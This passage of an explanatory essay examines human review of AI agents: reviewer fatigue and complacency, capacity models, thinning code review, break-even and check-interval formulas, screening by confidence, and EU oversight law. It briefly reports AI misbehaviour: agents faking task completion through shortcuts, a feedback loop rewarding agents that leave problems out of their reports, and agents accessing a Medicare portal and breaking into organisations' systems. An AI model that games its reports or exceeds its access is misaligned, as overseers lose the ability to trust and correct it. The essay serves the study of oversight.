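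The 68% figure is based on 60 answers, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and many respondents came through the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues treat the results as evidence of how developers work rather than as lasting estimates. The figure may also combine agents that stop in the middle of a long task with agents that finish a short one and hand the result to a user. More than 90% of the agents in the survey serve human users.

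The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, which said they limited the number of steps because of hard problems, unpredictable planning and slow responses. Sixteen teams had their agents follow a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. The only team that let an agent explore freely did so in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks. Waiting for a person is often acceptable, since 66% of survey respondents could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. None of this measures how much safety the stops provide, because nobody compared the same agents with different limits.

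Some teams decide when to require review based on what the agent is about to do. One team lets an agent recommend changes to live computer systems, but an engineer must approve each change before it takes effect. Other teams have another model rate its confidence in each answer. They send low-confidence answers to experts and have people check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

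## Do people review less well when they review more?

In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the reviewer's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% as her review rate rose from 10% to 100%. Those figures were invented. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch radar screens, search luggage and monitor automatic controls, and they have found three effects that could cause such a fall. The effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

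### Three ways to miss a fault

First, attention falls over time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small, regular steps. Now and then it moved twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of these double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the rest of a two-hour session. Reading code is more varied than watching a dial, so the figures don't apply directly. But a higher review rate means longer sessions, unless more people share the work.

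Second, people are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did, apparently because they gave up sooner when there was nearly always nothing to find.

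This effect depends on the share of reviewed items that are faulty, so it can appear even when the reviewer is well rested. In the earlier example with three risk groups, 6% of the high-risk outputs were faulty, compared with 1% of all outputs. A reviewer who goes from reading only the high-risk group to reading everything encounters faults a sixth as often, and she will probably recognise a smaller share of them.

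The third effect is over-reliance on a system that is usually right. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the evidence. In one of the main experiments, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system handled engine faults, sometimes unsuccessfully. People noticed 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when it alternated between high and low.

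People noticed nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do, so over-reliance is partly a decision about where to direct attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found over-reliance in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. Someone who approves an agent's actions while doing her own work is in a similar position to the participants who also had to fly the aircraft. Each correct action she reviews also gives her more reason to trust the next one.

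### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calculated how reviewer fatigue would affect a system in which an agent's risky actions wait for a person's approval. The calculation uses 125 actions of a coding agent, such as installing a package or deploying a program. Many are deliberately hard cases. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The 83 actions in the last two groups count as dangerous.

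Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the others run automatically. Lowering the threshold therefore raises the escalation rate. The chance that the reviewer judges an escalated dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of actions she has received so far and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, catches 80% of dangerous actions by the 35th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards.

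| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action let through a share of dangerous actions 13 to 17 percentage points higher than escalating at the best rate did. It was still better than escalating nothing, which would let all of them through.

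More review does harm here because each escalation pushes all the later ones one place down the queue. Suppose the reviewer receives a harmless action early in a long queue, and forty later actions fall in the range where her accuracy is dropping. The extra escalation lowers her accuracy on each of those forty by two percentage points. If two thirds of them are dangerous, she lets through about 0.5 more dangerous actions on average.

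Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from people, so the table shows the effects of that assumed fatigue but doesn't measure how much real reviewers tire. Unlike real people, the reviewer in the model is perfect when fresh and never recovers by taking a break. In the model, two thirds of the agent's actions are also dangerous, which is a far higher share than a real agent's would be.

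The labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reasonable, fully rested person might therefore approve some of the actions labeled dangerous that "get through".

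### People checking a coding agent

Experiments with real people suggest that reviewers' accuracy can be low well before they have had time to tire. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, visibly broken for another, and for the third contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

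Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. They had to hand over every task themselves, so their review rate was always 1. The experiment therefore can't show how accuracy changes with the review rate, but it does show that full review can leave most defects unfixed. It measured code quality, not safety.

The participants mostly didn't know that they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company would have learned little about which approvals to recheck by asking reviewers how sure they were.

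The time people spent on a task was a better guide to whether they resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the difference must be the time it took to repair the code, so it doesn't prove that five more minutes of reading would have exposed the other defects. People also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved the defect (62%, compared with 43%), which fits with stopping to read or think. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

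The order of the tasks hints at over-reliance. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single good result may have been enough to make them less careful again. But only six people contributed to the second figure, the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, and participants did no better overall on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

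Fatigue did not show up in the results. Participants' physical arousal declined gradually over the session, but they resolved nearly twice as many silent defects in the second round. By then they had seen the results of their first three solutions and had more practice. The session also had only six tasks, which is far too few to represent a day of approvals.

In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, Dissanayake and colleagues found that some people relaxed their checks on purpose when little was at stake. Others noticed only afterwards that they had been checking less. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

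The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues mostly reviewed work after the agent had finished and did little real-time monitoring. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they also used shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Developers who rely on this shortcut miss any defect that doesn't cause a test to fail.

Some faults can't be seen from the result alone. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, reports 2026 fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Agents sometimes appeared to complete a task, but closer review found a shortcut or misaligned data behind the result. The laboratory's researchers examine the outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously, and this review takes expert time.

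Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the system can do, can observe what it is doing, has real control over it and can act in time. They add that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. This agrees with the aircraft experiment, though the fieldwork describes how oversight breaks down without measuring how often it does.

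Anthropic's published figures for Claude Code don't show how much fatigue matters. The 97% approval rate probably covers mostly harmless requests. The staged study shows how poor a single check can be, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it can't show whether people get worse at checking as they review more.

### Twice as many changes to review

Agents also produce more work for people to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for output to double through AI. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged into the main version. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their early 2025 level.

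The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

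Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows roughly where the extra work went.

| Human review | Of 1,000 pull requests before | Of 3,100 pull requests after |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Approval without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| None | 110 | 990 |

People reviewed more than before, but the number of changes that no person had looked at grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful review, but the figures don't prove that accuracy fell, because a reviewer can read a change closely and have no comments.

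Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. These changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and coverage fell because the total number of changes grew.

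Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal human review. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. The rate for a group it calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but already in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, only about half of that group's pull requests had a human review.

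*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than human ones, even though projects merged them faster.

Skipping a review can also be a sensible use of limited time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewers on these projects were apparently saving their attention for changes that could do more damage.

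### What flat merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality despite the thinner review. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

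These measures count against the worst possibility, that reviewers were letting through a lot of obviously broken code. If the measures captured every fault, they would also be good evidence of saturation, because they would show that human review coverage fell by 21 percentage points without any loss of quality. But automated review expanded at the same time and may have caught faults that people no longer looked for, so the figures don't show how much the missing human reviews would have added.

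The merge rate is a particularly poor measure of review quality because it would rise if reviewers approved everything without reading it. A revert is better evidence, but it happens only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

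Rare harms would barely affect either rate. Suppose developers normally revert 2% of changes, and less careful review doubles the share that leak customer data from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The revert rate would rise only from 2.00% to 2.01%, even if developers found and reverted every change that caused a leak. To find out whether its reviewers had become less accurate, a company would have to give them changes with known faults and count how many faults they found.

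### When a hasty approval becomes training data

Mistaken approvals can do further damage if developers train the next model on approved work as examples of good work. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, 100 of them badly. A reviewer who recognises 80% of the bad results mistakenly approves 20, and one who recognises 40% approves 60. Bad work then makes up about 2% of the approved examples in the first case and about 6% in the second.

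Hasty approvals are unlikely to be random, so they could do more harm than a few random mistakes would. A model can learn from labels that are mostly right, but a tired reviewer may pass anything with a confident summary and stop only at reports that mention problems. Training on her verdicts would reward the agent for leaving problems out of its reports, a form of overoptimisation in which her approval is the flawed measure.

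*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes this as a potential feedback loop, in which training on careless approvals produces agents whose work is harder to check, which leads to more careless approvals. Each step is plausible. People already tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them, and developers often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. The paper argues that the loop could occur but does not measure it.

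A direct test would have two groups review the same outputs, one rested and one at the end of a long shift. Researchers would train a copy of the agent on each group's approvals, and rested experts would judge the two agents without knowing which was which. Until someone does this, the size of fatigue's effect on the trained agent is unknown, and it could be small where automatic tests supply most of the training signal.

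### Can rest, better tools or fewer reviews restore accuracy?

The decline in attention over time seems the easiest of the three effects to reverse. Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept up their initial performance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks, task rotation and shared shifts for people who oversee agents, but gives no figures for how much these would help.

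Turan's formula shows how much sharing the reviewing could matter if fatigue were the only problem. Suppose reviewers with a capacity of 25 must check all 125 actions, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the list.

| Reviewers sharing the list | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0% |

The review rate is 1 in every row, so the harm in Turan's model comes from the load on each person. In the model, a company with enough reviewers could escalate everything safely. Real reviewers would still miss some faults even when fresh, and splitting the list among more people would not make dangerous actions less rare.

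When faults are rare, deployers can plant known errors among the real outputs, as airports do with images of weapons in X-ray scans. The reviewer then sees faults more often, and the deployer can measure her accuracy. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and others found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, made people more willing to report the rare targets that followed. Planted errors take up some of the reviewers' time, and someone has to make sure that none reaches a live system.

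Feedback may also reduce over-reliance. The rise from 28% to 51% in the coding experiment came after participants saw how their first solutions had performed, but the experiment had no control group without feedback. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy no better afterwards, so they seem to have improved without learning to tell which of their approvals were wrong.

Better tools help most when they make silent faults visible, since participants readily noticed defects once the checks failed. Explanations are less dependable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* accepts that better tools are necessary but points out that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that an explanation can be wrong or lead people to trust the system more than they should. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike designs that make them rely less on AI, which gives companies a reason not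 to build such designs.

The same paper suggests replacing many small approvals with a review of a complete piece of work, so that people can judge related actions together. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but this may be because plans contain more to object to. A fair test would show people the same faults for the same total time, once in a stream of single actions and once in a few complete pieces of work, and compare how many they caught.

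## When is another review worth its cost?

Whether another review is worth its cost depends on how likely harm is, how bad it would be and what the review costs. If harm is unlikely or would be minor, even a reviewer who misses nothing can be a waste of money. When the risk is high enough relative to the cost, a review can be well worth paying for even if the reviewer misses a fifth of the faults.

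### The rule for one action

Suppose an agent is about to act, and its developer can pay someone to look first. The action has a probability p of causing harm, and the harm would cost H. If the action is harmful, the reviewer stops it with probability d. The review costs c, which includes her time and the cost of making the agent wait. On average the review prevents p · d · H of harm, so it pays if

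p · d · H > c.

With p = 0.001, d = 0.8 and c = $2, the break-even harm is $2,500. If the harm would cost $1,000, the review prevents $0.80 of harm on average and isn't worth $2. If the harm would cost $100,000, the review prevents $80 on average, forty times its cost.

The rule can also be solved for p, the chance of harm. With $100,000 at stake, the review is worth its cost unless p is below 1 in 40,000. By the rule of 3, showing that p is that low would take about 120,000 harmless actions in a row by an agent that doesn't change in the meantime. A developer who drops the review sooner is relying on a guess about p.

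Reviewers also stop some harmless actions. If a reviewer refuses 1% of harmless actions and each refusal costs $50 in lost work, a review effectively costs $2.50 and the break-even harm rises to about $3,100. A review is worth more if it leads to a correction that prevents the same fault later, and less if it tires the reviewer and lowers d for the next actions.

Estimating d also costs money. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which analyses human audits of model outputs, notes that one verdict per output is enough when reviewers make almost no errors. Otherwise, auditors can correct for the errors if they can estimate the error rates from cases that experts have settled. If the error rates are unknown, single verdicts generally can't establish a model's accuracy, so auditors need repeated reviews or expert rulings, and c should include the cost of these.

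### How often to check a system that keeps running

Some faults do harm for as long as they last. A pricing agent that misreads an exchange rate, for instance, loses money on every sale until someone notices. Suppose a person checks the agent every h hours at a cost of c per check. Faults start at random, λ of them per hour on average, and each does L of harm per hour until the next check. A fault starts on average halfway between two checks, so it lasts h/2 hours. The total cost per hour is

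c/h + λLh/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, −c/h² + λL/2 = 0, which gives

h* = √(2c/(λL)).

With c = $200, one fault per 100 hours (λ = 0.01) and L = $100, the best interval is 20 hours.

| Hours between checks | Checking, per hour | Harm, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $2.50 | $40.00 | $42.50 |
| 40 | $5.00 | $20.00 | $25.00 |
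| 20 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 10 | $20.00 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| 5 | $40.00 | $2.50 | $42.50 |

Each time the interval between reviews is halved, the change prevents half as much harm as the previous halving and costs twice as much. Going from 80 hours to 40 prevents $20 of harm per hour at an added cost of $2.50 per hour, while going from 10 hours to 5 prevents only $2.50 per hour and adds $20.

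If a fault does 100 times as much harm per hour, the best interval shrinks only tenfold, to 2 hours, and the total cost rises to $200 an hour. The square root also reduces the effect of estimation errors. A fourfold error in λ or L makes the interval twice or half as long as the best one, which raises the total cost by only 25%.

Engineers have studied this trade-off for decades. Duncan (1956), in *The Economic Design of X̄ Charts Used to Maintain Current Control of a Process*, worked out how often a factory should sample its products, given the costs of sampling, of false alarms and of letting a faulty process run. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, estimated that a long computation that might crash should save its state at intervals equal to the square root of twice the product of the time a save takes and the average time between crashes.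 This is the formula above with c measured in hours and L equal to one hour of lost work per hour.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, derive the same rule for renewing an insured AI model that becomes less accurate over time. If a renewal costs C and the cost of the extra risk grows at a steady rate s, the best interval between renewals is √(2C/s). They also calculated the best intervals for AI that reads mammograms, without assuming steady growth. When the model's quality decayed at 10% a year, the best interval was 25.4 months for screening healthy women and 32.0 months for diagnosing women with symptoms or abnormal scans. At 60% a year, the intervals were 11.5 and 25.4 months. Under the square-root rule, decay six times as fast should shorten the interval by a factor of 2.4. The actual factor was 2.2 in screening but only 1.3 in diagnosis, so the rule can be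 a poor guide when risk doesn't grow steadily.

The formula for checks also requires that faults start at a constant average rate, that they be rare enough that two seldom overlap, and that every check find every fault and end the harm at once. If a check instead finds each fault with probability s, independently of earlier checks, a fault lasts h(1/s − ½) hours on average. When s is 0.8, the best interval in the example falls from 20 hours to 16 and the total cost rises to about $24 an hour. When s is 0.4, the best interval is 10 hours and the cost is about $40 an hour. Less accurate reviewers should therefore check more often, provided that a later check may find a fault they missed earlier.

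Faults can be harder to fix than to notice. In 31% of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent, tool or checker flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

### Two incidents that took months to come out

The h/2 in the formula is the detection delay, which in practice can be far longer than any interval in the table. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of this in August, one to three months later. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests dating from April. That gap of three to four months is an upper limit on the detection delay, because a company can discover an incident well before disclosing it.

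A fault that costs $100 an hour does $144,000 of harm if it runs for 60 days, compared with an average of $1,000 when people check every 20 hours. But neither incident shows that more human review would have helped. A long delay can mean that nobody looked, that people looked at the wrong records, or that they saw the right ones and didn't recognise the problem. More frequent checks shorten the delay only in the first case. Earlier discovery also helps less when the harm happens quickly. If an agent copies private records within minutes of a break-in, finding out a month earlier lets the owner warn people and change passwords, but it doesn't undo the copying.

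### Where averages mislead

The interval formula doesn't apply to irreversible harm. If a fault does all its harm H at the moment it occurs, as when an agent pays the wrong person, the cost per hour is c/h + λH. The second term no longer depends on h, so periodic checks can reduce it only by stopping a repetition. Restoring an earlier state doesn't help either, and Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent may repeat a payment.

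More frequent checks also do little to reduce fast harm. Suppose a faulty command does steady damage for one minute, until nothing is left to destroy. Checking every 20 hours prevents about 0.04% of the damage on average, and checking ten times as often prevents 0.4%. A company could spend ten times as much on reviewers and barely reduce the harm, while a program that stopped the command within a second would prevent nearly all of it.

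If reviewers can't see a fault, their chance of finding it, s, is zero, and reviewing more often doesn't help. Such faults can also distort the calculation for the others. A company that estimates the fault rate, λ, from the faults its reviewers report will miss the ones they can't see, conclude that faults are rare and review less often.

An average can also hide a small chance of a very large loss. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki compared two ways of setting the score above which AI flags a mammogram for follow-up. One minimised the average loss over a year, and the other minimised the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. In their model of screening, the first method flagged 0.8% of examinations and found 16% of the cancers, while the second flagged 15.9% and found 67%. Losses in the worst 5% of outcomes were 51% higher under the first method.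 A missed cancer cost the provider about 10 times as much as a false alarm on average, but 82 times as much in the worst scenarios.

The break-even rule can undervalue reviews that guard against rare disasters because it considers only the average loss. A 1-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an expected cost of $1,000 per action. But a company that could survive many $1 million losses might not survive a single $1 billion loss, so it may reasonably pay for reviews that the average wouldn't justify.

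### Screening by machine before people review

Most individual actions carry too little risk to justify a person's review. A company can instead have a program examine every action and send only the suspicious ones to people.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A screening program flags 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The 90% rate is close to the 89% of staged commands that Anthropic's automated check blocked. People review the 5,085 flagged actions instead of all 100,000, which costs about $10,000 instead of $200,000 at $2 per review. If they recognise 80% of the dangerous actions they see, they stop 72, compared with 80 under full review.

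Screening changes which reviews are worthwhile. About 1.8% of the flagged actions are dangerous, so even if a dangerous action would do only $1,000 of harm, reviewing a flagged action prevents $14 of harm on average, compared with $0.80 for an action chosen at random. Only 10 of the roughly 95,000 unflagged actions are dangerous, so reviewing them all pays only if each dangerous one would do more than $23,700 of harm. If each would do $100,000 of harm, reviewing every action is still the better choice, even with a good screen.

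The sum depends heavily on how many dangerous actions the program misses.

| Dangerous actions flagged | Actions people review | Dangerous actions they stop | Harm at which reviewing the rest also pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5,094 | 79 | $237,000 |
| 90% | 5,085 | 72 | $23,700 |
| 60% | 5,055 | 48 | $5,900 |

The reviewers' workload is almost the same in every row, so they would not notice if the program began to miss more dangerous actions. Random reviews of unflagged actions would reveal the change only slowly, because at a flag rate of 90%, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing any dangerous actions. Testing with planted faults takes less effort, but it covers only the kinds of danger that someone thought to plant.

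A screen can also fail to give any answer. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a language model that judges whether logical formulas are correct, so people can check the doubtful ones first. Accuracy rose fastest with the first groups people reviewed. When the model's judgement was unreadable, the system kept the original formula, which often happened to be right. The paper nevertheless recommends sending these cases to people immediately, because an unreadable judgement gives no information about whether the formula needs correcting.

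### Two agents with nearly the same accuracy

An agent's own confidence can serve as the screen. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a person. If a share e of the cases goes to people who get a fraction a_h of them right, and the system is right on a fraction a of the rest, the overall reliability is

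(1 − e) · a + e · a_h.

The researchers picked each system's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed if its overall reliability was at least 76%, with 95% confidence. The table compares two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. The formula gives the accuracy on unreviewed cases.

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to people | Accuracy on unreviewed cases | Overall reliability |
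|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 84% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review to pass because its confidence was a less reliable sign of whether it was right. If a review costs $20, GPT-5.4 would have to cost $1.92 less per case to run to make up the difference. If Claude Sonnet 5's cases had been picked for review at random, people would have had to review roughly three quarters of them to reach the same 85.6%.

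No person reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right. GPT-5.4 would still have passed if reviewers were right at least 80.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 if they were right at least 67.7% of the time. The 90% may be optimistic, because cases that a system is unsure about are probably hard for people too. The study measured task performance (whether answers about past cases were correct), not harm to patients.

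At a reliability target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people, largely because of how the researchers chose thresholds. They added a safety margin of five points, so the target required an estimated reliability of 90%, which is exactly what they assumed reviewers would achieve. Nearly full review was therefore unavoidable, and this part of the curve is weak evidence of how much review the systems need for higher reliability.

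Some systems gave too little information to screen with. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values, and no threshold met the target unless every case went to a person. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to people and reached an estimated 76.2%, but this was too close to the target to tell from 375 test cases whether it had met it.

### How much review an insurer would pay for

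*Algorithmic Insurance* also contains a calculation of the best review rate. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki imagine a radiologist who reviews a share r of the mammograms that an AI system reads, while the insurer lowers the premium as review prevents losses. They assume that full review would halve the losses, that partial review prevents losses in proportion to r^1.5, and that its cost rises with r³. If A is the premium without review and c₀ the cost of reviewing everything, the company gains

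½ · A · r^1.5 − c₀ · r³,

which is largest at r = (A/4c₀)^(2/3). The best rate is 33% in screening and 46% in diagnosis. For screening, with 50,000 examinations a year, their inputs imply a premium of about $1.34 million and a cost of $1.75 million for full review.

| Share reviewed | Cost of review | Premium saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| 33% | $63,000 | $127,000 | $64,000 |
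| 50% | $218,000 | $237,000 | $19,000 |
| 100% | $1,747,000 | $671,000 | −$1,076,000 |

This optimum comes from assumed curves, not an experiment. The benefit curve has increasing rather than diminishing returns, since it grows as r^1.5. Review stops being worthwhile in the model only because its cost rises even faster. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki justify the steep cost curve by arguing that partial review can concentrate on uncertain cases, while full review requires extra staff. But under that curve, the first third of the reviews costs less than 4% as much as reviewing every examination. If the radiologist charged the same $34.93 for every examination, reviewing a third of them would cost about $576,000 and save $127,000, and no review rate would pay for itself. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki found a best rate between zero and one with almost all the alternative curves they tried.

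The best rate depends just as much on whose losses are counted. The rates of 33% and 46% are best for a company that considers only its premium. When Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also counted the losses the company bears itself and the capital it must hold against them, the best rate in both settings was 100%. Even that calculation leaves out most of the harm to patients, because they assumed that only 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim.

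### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use, to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 14* describes the required measures as proportional to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This general standard sets no review rate or interval. The Act, as adopted in 2024, is more specific about identifying people remotely from biometric data, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

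These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, credit checks, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. These dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system already on the market before its date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although separate rules apply to systems for public authorities.

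Organisations that use high-risk systems must also ensure that the people overseeing them are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says regulators will presume that a company following the coming standards complies with the corresponding duties, so what counts as enough oversight will depend partly on those standards.

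Regulators will need a way to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a trained reviewer and a stop button exist, but only an experiment can estimate d, the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action. A company could therefore pass the checklist with a d close to zero.

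The Act's standard allows different kinds of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can correct or halt a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it. A hospital might have a radiologist correct individual reports and a developer watch for a gradual decline in accuracy. The break-even rule suits the radiologist's decisions, and the interval formula suits the developer's.

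### Should cost decide, or should the law require review?

One argument for letting cost decide is that reviews use resources that could prevent more harm elsewhere. In their critique of the draft AI Act, Kretschmer and colleagues argue that overseeing algorithms takes highly trained people away from other work, and that content moderation can cause them lasting distress. They expect companies to find ways around rules that prescribe specific actions in advance, and would rather make companies pay for harmful outcomes. If a country changes its number plates, for example, the developer of a plate-reading system would be liable for updating it, while a car park using the system would bear the loss when someone enters with a fake plate. For systems that companies update continuously, such as chatbots, the developer and user would share liability for manipulation of the data.

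A company that is fully liable for harm has good reason to follow the break-even rule without being required to. It reviews an action when p · d · H exceeds c, and it uses a test or a restriction instead when that prevents the same harm for less money. A law that required people to review every action would rule out these savings and could lower accuracy by overloading the reviewers.

This argument depends on companies paying for all the harm they cause. Suppose a company expects to pay for only 2% of it, which is the share of missed cancers that lead to a paid claim in the mammography model. In the example at the start of this section, a review prevents $80 of harm in total but would then save the company only $1.60 on average, so a company minimizing its costs would skip a $2 review. Liability also can't make a company pay more than it owns, which matters most for the largest harms.

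Required review also has an advantage when nobody knows p. A company that profits from faster work will be tempted to choose a low estimate, and for rare harms its own records can't prove the estimate wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against the risks of AI, but they warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of control. A law that required only a certain number of approvals would encourage this kind of oversight.

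The case for mandatory review is therefore strongest when an action is irreversible and would cause severe harm, mostly to people outside the company. Even then, the law should require evidence that reviewers recognise dangerous actions and can stop them in time. For small errors that are easy to undo, a fixed review rate would mostly waste money, and the interval formula is a better guide.

Some actions are too fast or too complex for any reviewer. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible. Requiring a reviewer's signature on such actions would protect nobody, and a law meant to prevent harm from them would have to limit what the system may do.
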